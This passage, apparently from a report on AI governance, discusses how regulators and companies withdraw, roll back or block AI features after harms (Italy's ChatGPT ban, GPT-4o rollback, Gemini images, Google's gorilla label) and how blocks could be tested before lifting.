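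A regulator can require a company to fix a withdrawn AI system before restoring it. In 2023, after a data breach exposed some users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring, after correcting several of the violations the authority had identified. Popchanovska and colleagues present this as a complete cycle, in which evidence of harm led to a restriction, which then led to changes. The authority continued its investigation after the service returned.

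A withdrawal harms ordinary users, including those who have done nothing wrong. Italians lost ChatGPT for several weeks, and teenagers who used Character.AI harmlessly lost open-ended chat along with those at risk. Rolling back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, harms users less because they still have a working product, but it is possible only when an acceptable earlier version exists. Gemini's image feature was three weeks old when it failed, so Google had no proven version to return to.

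A company can test whether it still needs a block without lifting it. Google could let its model assign the gorilla label without showing it to users, then have testers count the errors on a varied set of photographs. OpenAI could ask a new model about the people on its list and check the answers against the facts before any user sees them. Either test would give the company a reason to lift the block or keep it, without exposing users to the original harm.
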